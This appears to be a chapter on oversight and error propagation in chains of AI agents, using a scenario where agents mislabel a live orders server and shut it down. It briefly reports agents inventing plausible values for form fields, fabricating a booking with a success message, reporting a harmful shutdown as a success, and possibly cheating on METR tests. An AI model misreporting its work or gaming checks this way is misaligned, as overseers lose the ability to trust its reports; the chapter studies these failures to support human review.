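Nobody could have inspected 1,500 trades a second. Agents act more slowly, but they can still act faster than a person can check. Suppose a company's agents take 600 actions an hour, where an action is one call to a tool, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. The reviewer can check 30 an hour, or 5%. If the agents must wait for approval, they slow to 30 actions an hour. If they don't wait, the backlog grows by 570 actions an hour. After an eight-hour shift it holds 4,560 actions, which would take one person another 152 hours to check.

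Checking everything would take 20 reviewers working at once. If the agents ran around the clock all week, the company would need 84 full-time reviewers (20 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours), and their wages could easily exceed what the agents save. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine in multi-agent systems is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

The reviewer could instead check a random 5%. This works fairly well when copies repeat the same mistake. If it occurs 60 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, and the reviewer can then search for the others. A mistake that occurs only once, such as the wrong label on the orders server, has a 5% chance of being in the sample.

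Most companies would rather check the risky actions. Suppose 570 of the 600 actions only read or record something, and 30 change a machine or an account. Suppose also that each group contains three wrong actions, and that a reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong actions they check.

| Actions checked each hour | Wrong changes that get through | Wrong records that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
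| Random 30 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| The 30 changes | 0.6 | 3 |
| All 600, by 20 reviewers | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the same effort, checking the changes stops 2.4 wrong actions an hour, ten times as many as random checks. But it leaves the reviewer no spare time, so a busy hour with 45 changes creates a queue of 15. It also lets every wrong record through. In the example, the scanning agent wrongly records that the orders server is an unused test machine, and no person looks at that record. A reviewer first sees the problem when the fixing agent asks to shut down what it describes as an unused test server. The request matches everything the earlier agents recorded, and the reviewer has two minutes to check it.

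### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The 80% in this calculation is an assumption, and a real reviewer may do much worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it. Psychologists described it among pilots long before language models existed. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. If one request in 300 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 30 an hour sees an average of one error every ten hours. Someone who approved all 300 without reading them would be right 99.7% of the time, and their approval log would look almost the same as a careful reviewer's.

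Knight's 97 unread e-mails show how staff can miss a real warning among messages they have learned to ignore. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, because senior staff noticed the growing position and the monitoring program did little to help them judge it.

Careful checking also takes up time that companies hope to save. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Freelancers who gave the whole task to AI worked 17.7% slower, partly because checking and correcting the results took so long. The slowdown figure is uncertain for two reasons. Only about a quarter of the human sessions involved AI, and in a quarter of those the freelancer handed over the whole task, which leaves about three sessions. The researchers also suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole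 task. Even so, a manager who bought agents to save time will be tempted to cut the checking.

Neither case measures how often reviewers approve an agent's wrong action, and that rate matters as much as the number of actions they see. If the reviewer in the example caught only 40% of the wrong changes, 1.8 an hour would get through instead of 0.6.

### Measures that support reviewers

A company can limit how many requests a reviewer handles and make the agents wait when the queue is full. Suppose a limit of 15 requests an hour gives the reviewer four minutes for each and raises the share of errors recognised from 40% to 90%. If three in every 30 changes are wrong, the reviewer would stop 1.35 wrong changes an hour, compared with 1.2 when handling 30 requests an hour. The other 15 changes would have to wait, so the agents would work at half the speed. To restore that speed, the company would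 have to pay for another reviewer, and without a firm limit it will probably ask the first one to hurry.

Sorting by risk makes better use of the same review hours, and METR does something similar with its own tests. It runs about 1,000 attempts for each model it evaluates. Language models, keyword searches and people flag attempts in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers then check the flagged ones. The attempts should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of preparation and technical restarts. Any sorting of this kind will miss false records that are not flagged.

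Review also depends on what the reviewer can see. Knight's monitoring program showed the position in each account but not the limit, so only someone who knew the limit could recognise the danger. Similarly, a request to shut down an "unused test server" leaves out the evidence for calling it unused. If the request also showed that the inventory lists no owner and that the scan ran only at night, the reviewer would have a reason to ask someone before approving it.

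Some checks take far less effort before the work starts. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the new code's installation could have prevented Knight's loss. Knight would have had to check eight servers in the days before 1 August, rather than deal with 4 million trades afterwards. Before 20 copies of an agent apply the rule that machines with no owner and little traffic count as unused, a company could have a person approve it. This approval would be less useful for agents than for a script, because an agent can apply a rule in ways that nobody expected.

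A company can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors among the real requests. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A planted request might ask to shut down a machine that the company knows is in use, and the harness would block the action even if the reviewer approved it. Twenty planted requests would make up less than 2% of a reviewer's 1,200 weekly checks. If the reviewer caught 14 of them, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The planted errors also have to resemble the difficult real ones. A request to shut down a server called "live-orders" would be easy to reject, so it would reveal little about whether the reviewer would catch a request to shut down a server that is in use but has "test"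 in its name.

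## What one agent hands to the next, and what is lost

The scanning agent's notes record some doubt about the orders server, but the shutdown request that reaches the reviewer contains none, because each agent passes on only part of the information it has.

### Inside a handoff

By morning the scanning agent's context holds thousands of lines of scanner output, inventory records and notes. Its note on the orders server reads "probably unused, almost no traffic overnight". The ranking agent needs a short entry for each machine, so the scanning agent leaves out most of what is in its context and writes "unused test machine".

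The ranking agent then receives the entry in a file. The file arrives intact, so an engineer looking for a technical fault would find none.

The ranking agent has to interpret the entry without the scanner output. The "status" column in its own table allows only "in use" or "unused", and the agent enters "unused". The planning agent reads that field and reasonably decides to switch the machine off.

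Reid and colleagues suggest logging each agent's input and what the agent inferred from it. Here, such a log would show an investigator that "unused test machine" was the scanning agent's guess. A log of the messages alone would begin with that phrase, which looks like an observation.

Other details can drop out in the same way:

| Detail | Before the handoff | After the handoff | Possible mistake |
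|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "Probably unused" | "Unused" | The planning agent treats a guess as settled |
| Source | A guess from the machine's name | The same entry that an owner's confirmation would produce | No agent asks a person |
| Date | Scanned from 1 to 4 a.m. on 3 March | No date | Another agent relies on the entry in June |
| Units | "Idle: 20 minutes" | "Idle: 20" | The next agent reads it as 20 days |
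| Original goal | Fix weaknesses without interrupting the business | "Switch off this machine" | The fixing agent reports the shutdown as a success |
| Limits on access | Host list, for the security team only | Host list | The reporting agent e-mails it to every manager |

Limits are easy to lose because they often apply to the whole job rather than to one agent's part of it. *EAIR* (2026), a catalogue of the risks that arise when agents interact inside a company, lists what must be preserved when one agent delegates work to another: who made the request, what permissions apply, who is responsible for each duty and which role may decide what. In one of its examples, a support agent and a customer-retention agent each pay compensation to customers. Every payment is within the paying agent's rules, but the total exceeds a cap that both agents share.

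### What MAST counted

The best-known attempt to count failures in systems of several agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,642 records of seven such systems working on programming, maths and general tasks. Each system failed at between 41% and 87% of its tasks.

Six experts first read 150 of the records without preset categories. Each spent more than 20 hours reading, because the records averaged over 15,000 lines. From their notes, the researchers defined 14 types of failure. Three experts then labelled the same records separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round until they largely agreed. Their agreement reached 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

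OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were also on their list.

The 14 failure types fall into three classes. System design accounts for 44.2% of the labelled failures, such as agents repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements or not recognising when to stop. Poor checking of the result accounts for 23.5%. The remaining 32.3% is what Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment, and this figure is the source of the common claim that a third of failures come from miscoordination.

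That figure overstates the role of handoffs. In the largest type in the class, which accounts for 13.2% of all failures, an agent's action does not match its own reasoning. In another 7.4%, an agent wanders off the task. Both can happen to an agent working alone. The types that most clearly concern a handoff are going ahead without asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%). Together they make up less than a tenth of all failures.

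In one of the rare cases of withheld information, a supervising agent gave an agent operating a phone app an e-mail address as the username. The phone agent had looked up the app's documentation, which required a phone number instead. When the login failed, the phone agent reported only that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong with them, the login kept failing, and the task failed.

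The 0.85% probably underestimates how often information goes missing. A labeller notices an omission when it makes a login fail repeatedly, but a dropped "probably" causes no visible trouble. In the example, all five agents would finish their work, and the record would look like a success until customers complained. Cemri and colleagues also point out that the same symptom can have different causes. When a fact is missing, the sender may have withheld it, the receiver may have ignored it, or an agent may have lost part of its context.

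The study used models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Its failure rates are therefore a poor guide to agents in late 2026, but researchers still use its categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to three newer models and found that wrong verification, in which an agent checks a faulty result and passes it, best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some gap is inevitable, since a run is more likely to succeed when the check catches the error.

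Later work on debates between agents also suggests that catching errors matters more than avoiding them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates and 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

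Agents in a chain have fewer chances to recover from an error than agents in a debate, because they usually read their input only once, while debaters read one another's answers several times. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. They used open models, some of them small, so stronger models may behave differently. If the result carries over to chains, giving a ranking agent access to the scan log would help more than adding two ranking agents that read the same summary.

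### Where doubt goes missing

The word "probably" is only one sign of doubt a system produces. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the others. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it could produce next, and a low probability can mean the model had several plausible answers. Software can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. A search tool can report that it found little relevant material, and a second model can score the first one's work.

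Xia and colleagues describe a sign of doubt and its context with six items:

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

In its notes, the scanning agent used the word "probably" to mark its doubt about the orders server's status. That doubt is relevant to deciding whether to investigate further. But only the scanning agent can read its notes, so no other agent, however careful, can take the doubt into account.

The survey follows signals across two boundaries. The first is between the model and the software around it. If that software keeps the model's text but discards the probabilities, no other program can use them. The second is between the system and the people who rely on it. Suppose an employee asks an assistant whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops, and the assistant's search finds rules for employees but almost nothing about contractors. The software can record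 this gap, search again or warn the employee. If it passes on only the drafted answer, the employee sees a fluent paragraph that looks as certain as any other. A company cannot fix this later by requiring people to review uncertain answers, because nothing marks the answer as uncertain.

A signal can also survive the handoff but change meaning. The scanning agent might attach 95% confidence to its entry, meaning it is 95% sure it copied the inventory record correctly. If the ranking agent reads this as a 95% chance that the server is unused, the number makes the error worse.

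An agent may not check the evidence passed to it, even when it could see that the evidence is weak. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a line of agents estimating a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### What repeated rewriting does

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tend to drop words such as "probably". They gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The models had to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it for different readers, as news for the scientific sentences and in plain language for a patient for the medical ones. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its new version and judged which expressed more certainty. People often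 disagree about such comparisons, but in a test with 129 participants the model matched the average judgement better than a typical participant did.

On average across the four tasks, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of the sentences. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Meta's Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical sentences. News rewriting was the worst task, with changes in up to 75% of sentences.

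The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, while the change in the medical sentences kept growing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The medical sentences are more like an agent's notes on a server, because they describe observations of one case and contain many words such as "possibly".

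A handoff usually covers more than one sentence, and the models changed certainty less often in longer texts. When they rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences, though Belem and colleagues have not checked this measurement against human judgement as thoroughly. At a rate of 2%, an inventory of 8,000 hosts would still have 160 entries with changed certainty.

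Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, but on medical paraphrases the two changed certainty at almost the same rate. When the five models were told to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases.

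Rewriting can damage facts as well as expressions of doubt. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. They ran ten such pairs in a row, 20 edits in all, on documents from 52 fields of work. For each edit, the model started a fresh session with the current files and no memory of earlier edits, much like an agent in a chain.

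By the end, the 19 models had lost or corrupted half of the content on average. The best three damaged 19% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), 27% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 29% (GPT-5.4). A short test would have missed most of this, since Gemini's documents were still 97% intact after the first pair of edits.

About 80% of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each caused a loss of at least ten percentage points. Gemini had no failure of that size in 62% of its runs, so a company that tests a chain only a few times could easily see only good runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. In a host inventory, counting the rows would reveal a missing server but not a server with the wrong status.

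Laban and colleagues then gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored six points lower on average with the tools, partly because they had much more text to process and partly because they often rewrote files by hand instead of using code to make small changes.

These numbers come from a deliberately hard test. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same team, stresses that the harness was simple and that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. It adds that Python code lost less than 1% on average. Newer models also did far better than older ones. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content, while GPT-4o, which was 16 months older, preserved only 14.7%. Models released since the spring of 2026 have probably improved further. A host inventory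 is more regular than most prose, so it may fare better than the average document, but nobody can test it by running it, as a programmer can with code.

Narrower instructions don't fully prevent changes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models asked to correct only an essay's grammar still altered its meaning. Using different models along the chain doesn't necessarily help either. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rephrased 30 news articles up to 100 times. The text drifted from the original fastest when three different models took part. Those models were small by current standards, and few company chains have close to 100 links.

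The simplest way to avoid this kind of damage is to have software copy the scanning agent's original entry to all four later agents, so that none of them depends on another's paraphrase. This costs more because each agent has more text to process, and the copy preserves any mistakes in the entry along with any doubts the scanning agent recorded.

### Free text and forms

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which the sender fills in fixed fields that software can check. An agent that sorts insurance claims would pass on a claim number, a policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and a list of documents, rather than a paragraph describing the claim.

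They illustrate the difference with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot looks up the conference and passes the request to a booking agent. If it does so in free text, its summary is accurate but omits where the contractor will depart from and which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most are, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

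If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the fields for the departure airport and cabin class stay empty. These gaps show what is missing while it is still easy to ask, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

The example works only because the chatbot leaves the unknown fields empty. A model can instead fill them with plausible values, like the agent that invented figures for bills it could not read. The risk is greater if the software rejects incomplete forms, because then a guess lets the task continue.

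Software can check that a field is present, that a date field contains a date and that a status is one of the permitted values, but these checks don't test whether the values are true. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which a user asked to visit the nonexistent "Colossus of Apollo" in Rhode Island. The planning agent made up an activity to match, and the next agent confirmed the booking. The output had the expected fields, including a success message and a booking number.

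The "status" column in the ranking agent's table has the same weakness. It also allows only "in use" and "unused", so an agent that is unsure can't record its doubt. Free text is better in this respect because the agent can write "probably".

Researchers disagree about how much handoffs would improve with better formats. Reid and colleagues count structured handoffs among the most effective measures, and quote GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". Cemri and colleagues doubt that message standards are enough, because the agents they studied misunderstood one another even when they shared a system and wrote in ordinary language. They think the sender often fails to work out what information the receiver needs. *ToMAS* (2026), a set of tests that builds on MAST, likewise starts from the observation that agents often exchange messages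 successfully but fail to combine the information each of them has.

Both views fit the travel example. The form helped because its designer knew that a booking needs a departure airport, so the chatbot did not have to work that out. A form cannot help with a need its designer overlooked. For instance, the designer of the inventory form may have had no reason to include a field for recording that the responsible engineer has left the company, although that fact would explain why the orders server has no owner.

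A better form for the server would therefore allow the status "unconfirmed" and have space for a free-text note. It would also record provenance, meaning where the data came from and who changed it. The entry could include the hours of the scan, a note that the status is a guess based on the machine's name, and a link to the scanner's log. The "confirmed by" field would be empty, so the planning agent could stop, as the booking agent did, and have someone find the owner. The software could reject any entry in that field that isn't the name of a current employee, but it could not verify that the employee had checked the server.

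## The arithmetic of errors in a chain

Each agent can make a mistake even with a good form at every handoff. The chance that the final result is wrong depends on how often each agent makes mistakes, how many agents there are, and how often later agents repair earlier mistakes.

### Errors that nobody repairs

Suppose each agent in a chain has a 2% chance of making an error, whatever the others do, and no agent repairs another's mistake. The result is right only if every agent is right. For two agents the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and each further agent multiplies it by 0.98 again. If d agents each err with probability e, the chance that the chain fails is

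1 − (1 − e)^d

With e = 2%, the chance that the chain fails is 9.6% for five agents and 33.2% for 20. From 35 agents on, the chain fails more often than it succeeds. Cutting the error rate to 1% moves that point to 69 agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how much small improvements matter.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the formula for chains of agents under attack, but the same algebra applies to ordinary mistakes. The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that every agent has the same error rate, and that any error makes the final result wrong. Maloyan calls it a coarse upper bound because real chains often fail less than it predicts.

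A chain of five agents that each fail on 2% of tasks may fail less often than the 9.6% calculated for independent errors, because later agents sometimes repair mistakes and agents running on similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. If all five failed on exactly the same 2% of tasks, the chain would fail 2% of the time, though such shared mistakes are harder to notice. Unequal error rates are easier to handle because the same multiplication still works. Four agents at 2% and one at 10% give a chain failure rate of 1 − 0.98^4 × 0.90, or 17%.

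*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster on long tasks than the formula predicts, and attributes this to correlated errors. That explanation is unlikely, because when errors cluster in a few runs, more runs usually have none. An error rate that rises during the work would explain it better. Sinha and colleagues found such a rise when language models kept a running total of numbers. Accuracy fell as the context grew, even if every earlier answer in it was correct, and fell further if the context contained the model's own mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. The formula is therefore an upper bound only if no agent's error rate rises above e.

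Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the formula fitted METR's early results for single agents well, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because newer analysis suggested that the risk falls during a task. Agents would then succeed more often on long tasks than the formula predicts, and less often on short ones.

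*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of a company's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is only 2.2%, although no task has become safer. If the company assumed a 5.5% risk at every step, it would expect 68% of its 20-step tasks to fail, when the true figure is 53%.

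The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, because the formula gives a quick first estimate, and a large departure from it is a reason to look for repair, shared errors or a mixture of tasks.

### Adding repair

A more realistic calculation gives each agent a chance to repair a wrong input. Let w be the chance that the current output is wrong, and let c be the correction rate, the probability that the next agent repairs a wrong input. The next output can be wrong in two ways. Either the input was wrong and the agent did not repair it, which has probability w(1 − c), or the input was right and the agent introduced an error, which has probability (1 − w)e. Together these give

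next w = w(1 − c) + (1 − w)e

Take e = 2% and c = 20%. The first agent's output is wrong 2% of the time, the second's 3.6% and the third's 4.8%. The increases shrink because each agent receives more wrong inputs that it might repair and fewer right ones that it might spoil. The error rate levels off when repairs and new errors balance, so that wc = (1 − w)e, or

w = e/(e + c)

In this example the level is 9.1%, or about 91 wrong outputs in every 1,000. The next agent repairs 18 of those and spoils 18 correct ones, so the total stays the same.

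| Agents in the chain | Wrong with no repair | Wrong with c = 5% | Wrong with c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 21.9% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

A longer chain therefore isn't necessarily much less reliable. With a correction rate of 20%, a chain of 100 agents gives a wrong result only slightly more often than a chain of 20. Correction helps less in a chain of five, because only a few agents have a chance to fix an early error.

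The same reasoning shows when an extra agent helps. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) states that a round of revision helps only if it repairs more errors than it introduces. At the rates above, an agent that receives work with a 30% error rate reduces the rate to 25.4%, but one that receives work with a 2% error rate raises it to 3.6%. Adding a reviewing agent to an accurate chain can therefore make the results worse.

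*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) uses nearly the same equation, but allows an agent to repair an old error and introduce a new one in the same step. In this section's notation, the error rate then levels off at e/(e + c − ec), or 9.3% instead of 9.1%. Even if agents repaired every error they received, 2% of the results would be wrong, because nobody checks the last agent's work. The paper's main experiments simulated the equations without running any language models, so they confirm the algebra but give no evidence about real correction rates.

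Correcting errors frequently can help agents complete a very long task. Without correction, a task of a million steps has an even chance of success only if the error rate per step is below one in a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes agents that finished such a task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as they went. Judging whether a server is in use is harder to split into such small steps.

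### Real correction rates

No single figure for c applies to all agents. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by single agents browsing the web or using office software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 (52%). *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired 19% of its wrong steps. Both figures probably overstate the share of errors caught at a handoff, because these agents had many further steps in which to notice their own mistakes, while an agent in a chain often sees only a short summary of another agent's work.

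An agent can also suspect an error and fail to fix it. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied agents that debated a question or reviewed their own answers. When an agent changed an answer, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In debates on competition maths, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed 21% of the answers, and 84% of the new ones were wrong. About 3% of all answers went from wrong to right. More than half had started out wrong, which implies that each round corrected roughly 5% or 6% of the wrong answers. GPT-4.1 is an old model that answers without extended reasoning, and competition maths is hard, so agents on a company network could do much better.

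A capable agent may have a low correction rate because it trusts its input. If each agent worked from the original evidence and ignored its predecessor's answer, an agent with a 2% error rate would correct 98% of wrong inputs. But *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that a message from an earlier agent overrode up to 32% of the answers that the receiving agent would otherwise have got right, even though it had enough evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the log contained information that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs the agents did not use it.

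An average correction rate can also hide a large difference between kinds of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates malformed requests, which the software rejects, from requests that run normally but do the wrong thing. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making each kind of error, and later agents repair 90% of the first kind, which are visible, but only 2% of the second, which are silent. The average rate, 46%, would imply that a chain of 20 agents is wrong about 4% of the time. Calculating the two kinds separately gives about 16%, nearly all of it from silent errors. The wrong label on the orders server is a silent error, so a company that estimates c from failed logins and rejected requests will overestimate the chance that later agents correct it.

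### When repair gets harder at each stage

A mistake can also become harder to repair as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. A third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds", and a fourth approves the paragraph because its parts agree with one another. Anyone with Boeing's accounts could have checked the original figure in seconds, but to check the sentence about headwinds, they would first have to work out which figure it came from.

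Singh and Pawar describe this as a sequence of four states: a raw fact, a calculation, prose and an approved conclusion. Each of the three handoffs has an escape probability, the chance that an error gets past a check there. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the predicted chance that the error reaches the approved conclusion.

To measure these probabilities, they ran four agents on 140 questions about company filings. A researcher agent extracted figures from the filings, an analyst agent made calculations, a writer agent produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. After it finished, software altered two or three of its figures for each question, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. At each handoff, a program compared the figures with the source and passed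 any correction to the next agent.

| Handoff | Planted errors caught | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

With these checks, 16.2% of the planted errors survived in the final reports, compared with 60.7% without any checks. In a separate test, GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without seeing the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9% in the final reports.

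The results support the advice to check early, but the escape probabilities exaggerate how quickly errors become impossible to catch. Singh and Pawar calculated each probability from all 346 errors, including those that an earlier check had removed. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text at the last handoff, so the check there may have caught as many as 43% of the errors it could have found.

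Multiplying the probabilities is also doubtful, because the checks, like the agents, are not independent. The product is 10.6%, but 23.1% of the errors passed all three checks. Of the 85 errors that the first check missed, the later checks caught only five. All the checks matched numbers in the same way, so a figure written in a form that the program could not match would probably get past every one.

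Singh and Pawar also tried a single check after the reviewer agent, and 58.4% of the errors survived. This is a weak test of late checking because the check could not correct the errors it found. In the separate test, a program with access to the true figures still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so a late check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

Even without checks, 39% of the errors disappeared. Most of them disappeared at the writing stage, where the share of errors still present fell from 92.2% to 65.9%. The writer agent probably left many figures out of its short report, which removes errors without anyone noticing them. Checks caught an error in 266 cases, but in 87 of them the correction did not get through, and the next agent dropped the wrong figure without supplying the right one.

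The exact percentages apply only to this kind of chain. Financial figures have a known true value, and the study did not test alterations below 5%, which would be harder to spot. Its agents exchanged free text rather than structured handoffs and ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread in six kinds of workflow and found that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong message.

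### The mislabelled server

Before the five agents start work, the formula without repair gives a 9.6% chance that they will get a given machine wrong. Once the scanning agent has labelled the orders server "unused test machine", the same assumptions make the failure certain. With repair, the ranking, planning and fixing agents could each still prevent the shutdown by correcting the label, but the reporting agent acts too late to do so. The chance of a shutdown is the product of those three agents' values of 1 − c, the chance that each fails to correct the label.

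| Correction rates of the ranking, planning and fixing agents | Chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 86% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 51% |
| 20%, 10%, 5% | 68% |
| 20%, 10%, 60% | 29% |

The row with 20%, 10% and 5% follows the snowball pattern. The label becomes a status and then a reason for switching the server off, so each agent has less of the scanning agent's evidence to check. The escape probabilities from the finance study would be misleading here, because its checks compared each figure with a source known to be right, and the company has no such record of who uses the orders server.

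Repair does not have to become harder at every stage, though. The fixing agent has access to the server and could look for recent orders before shutting it down. If this check raised the agent's correction rate from 5% to 60%, the chance of a shutdown would fall from 68% to 29%, even if the earlier agents were no more careful.

### The chance of an error and its cost

The calculations so far count every wrong result the same, but some are harder to undo than others. If the reporting agent gives the wrong date for a repair, someone can correct the report later. If the fixing agent shuts down the orders server, the company loses orders until an engineer restarts it. If the fixing agent deletes a database that has no backup, nobody can recover the data.

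Wang, Wen and colleagues account for this possibility by adding a state of irreversible failure. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a clean run, and a 5% chance of turning an existing error into an irreversible failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. This rises to about 60% if agents have a 25% chance of recovering from an existing error at each step.

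*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. The paper contrasts an unintended deletion with a harmless sorting error. Suppose a wrong report costs the company $50 in staff time and a deleted database costs $500,000. If a chain only writes reports and is wrong 9% of the time, its errors cost an average of $4.50 per task. Another chain is wrong only 1% of the time, but one in 100 of its errors deletes the database and the rest are wrong reports. Its errors cost an average of about $50 per task, 11 times as much.

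The cost of an error also determines which checks are worth paying for. In the equations by Anand and Singh, a check pays for itself if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If 2% of inputs are wrong and a check catches half of them, it would prevent about 1% of the possible loss, which is 49 cents for a report and $4,900 for a deletion. A $5 check would therefore be worth paying for before a deletion but not before a routine report.

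Even an average cost can mislead, because the second chain's average of $50 per task comes from a $500,000 loss about once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of a few hundred tasks would probably include no deletions, so the chain would look like the better choice. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

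## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

Whether the orders server gets shut down depends on how often later agents correct a wrong label. Ordinary logs are a poor way to measure this because nobody knows in advance which entries are wrong. Researchers therefore plant an error themselves, so that they know where it started, the original wording, and which agents had a chance to catch it. Singh and Pawar did this by altering financial figures.

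### Two runs of the same task

An engineer could test the five-agent chain by running it twice on a copy of the company's records. The scanning agent's note reads "holds live customer orders" in one run and "unused test machine" in the other, and everything else stays the same. The engineer then compares each agent's input and output across the two runs. If the ranking agent's tables differ but the planning agent produces the same plan both times, the error stopped at the planning agent.

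Comparing only the final reports would hide this. The reports could match because every agent ignored the false note, or because two agents built on it and a third corrected the resulting errors, and those two chains deserve very different amounts of trust.

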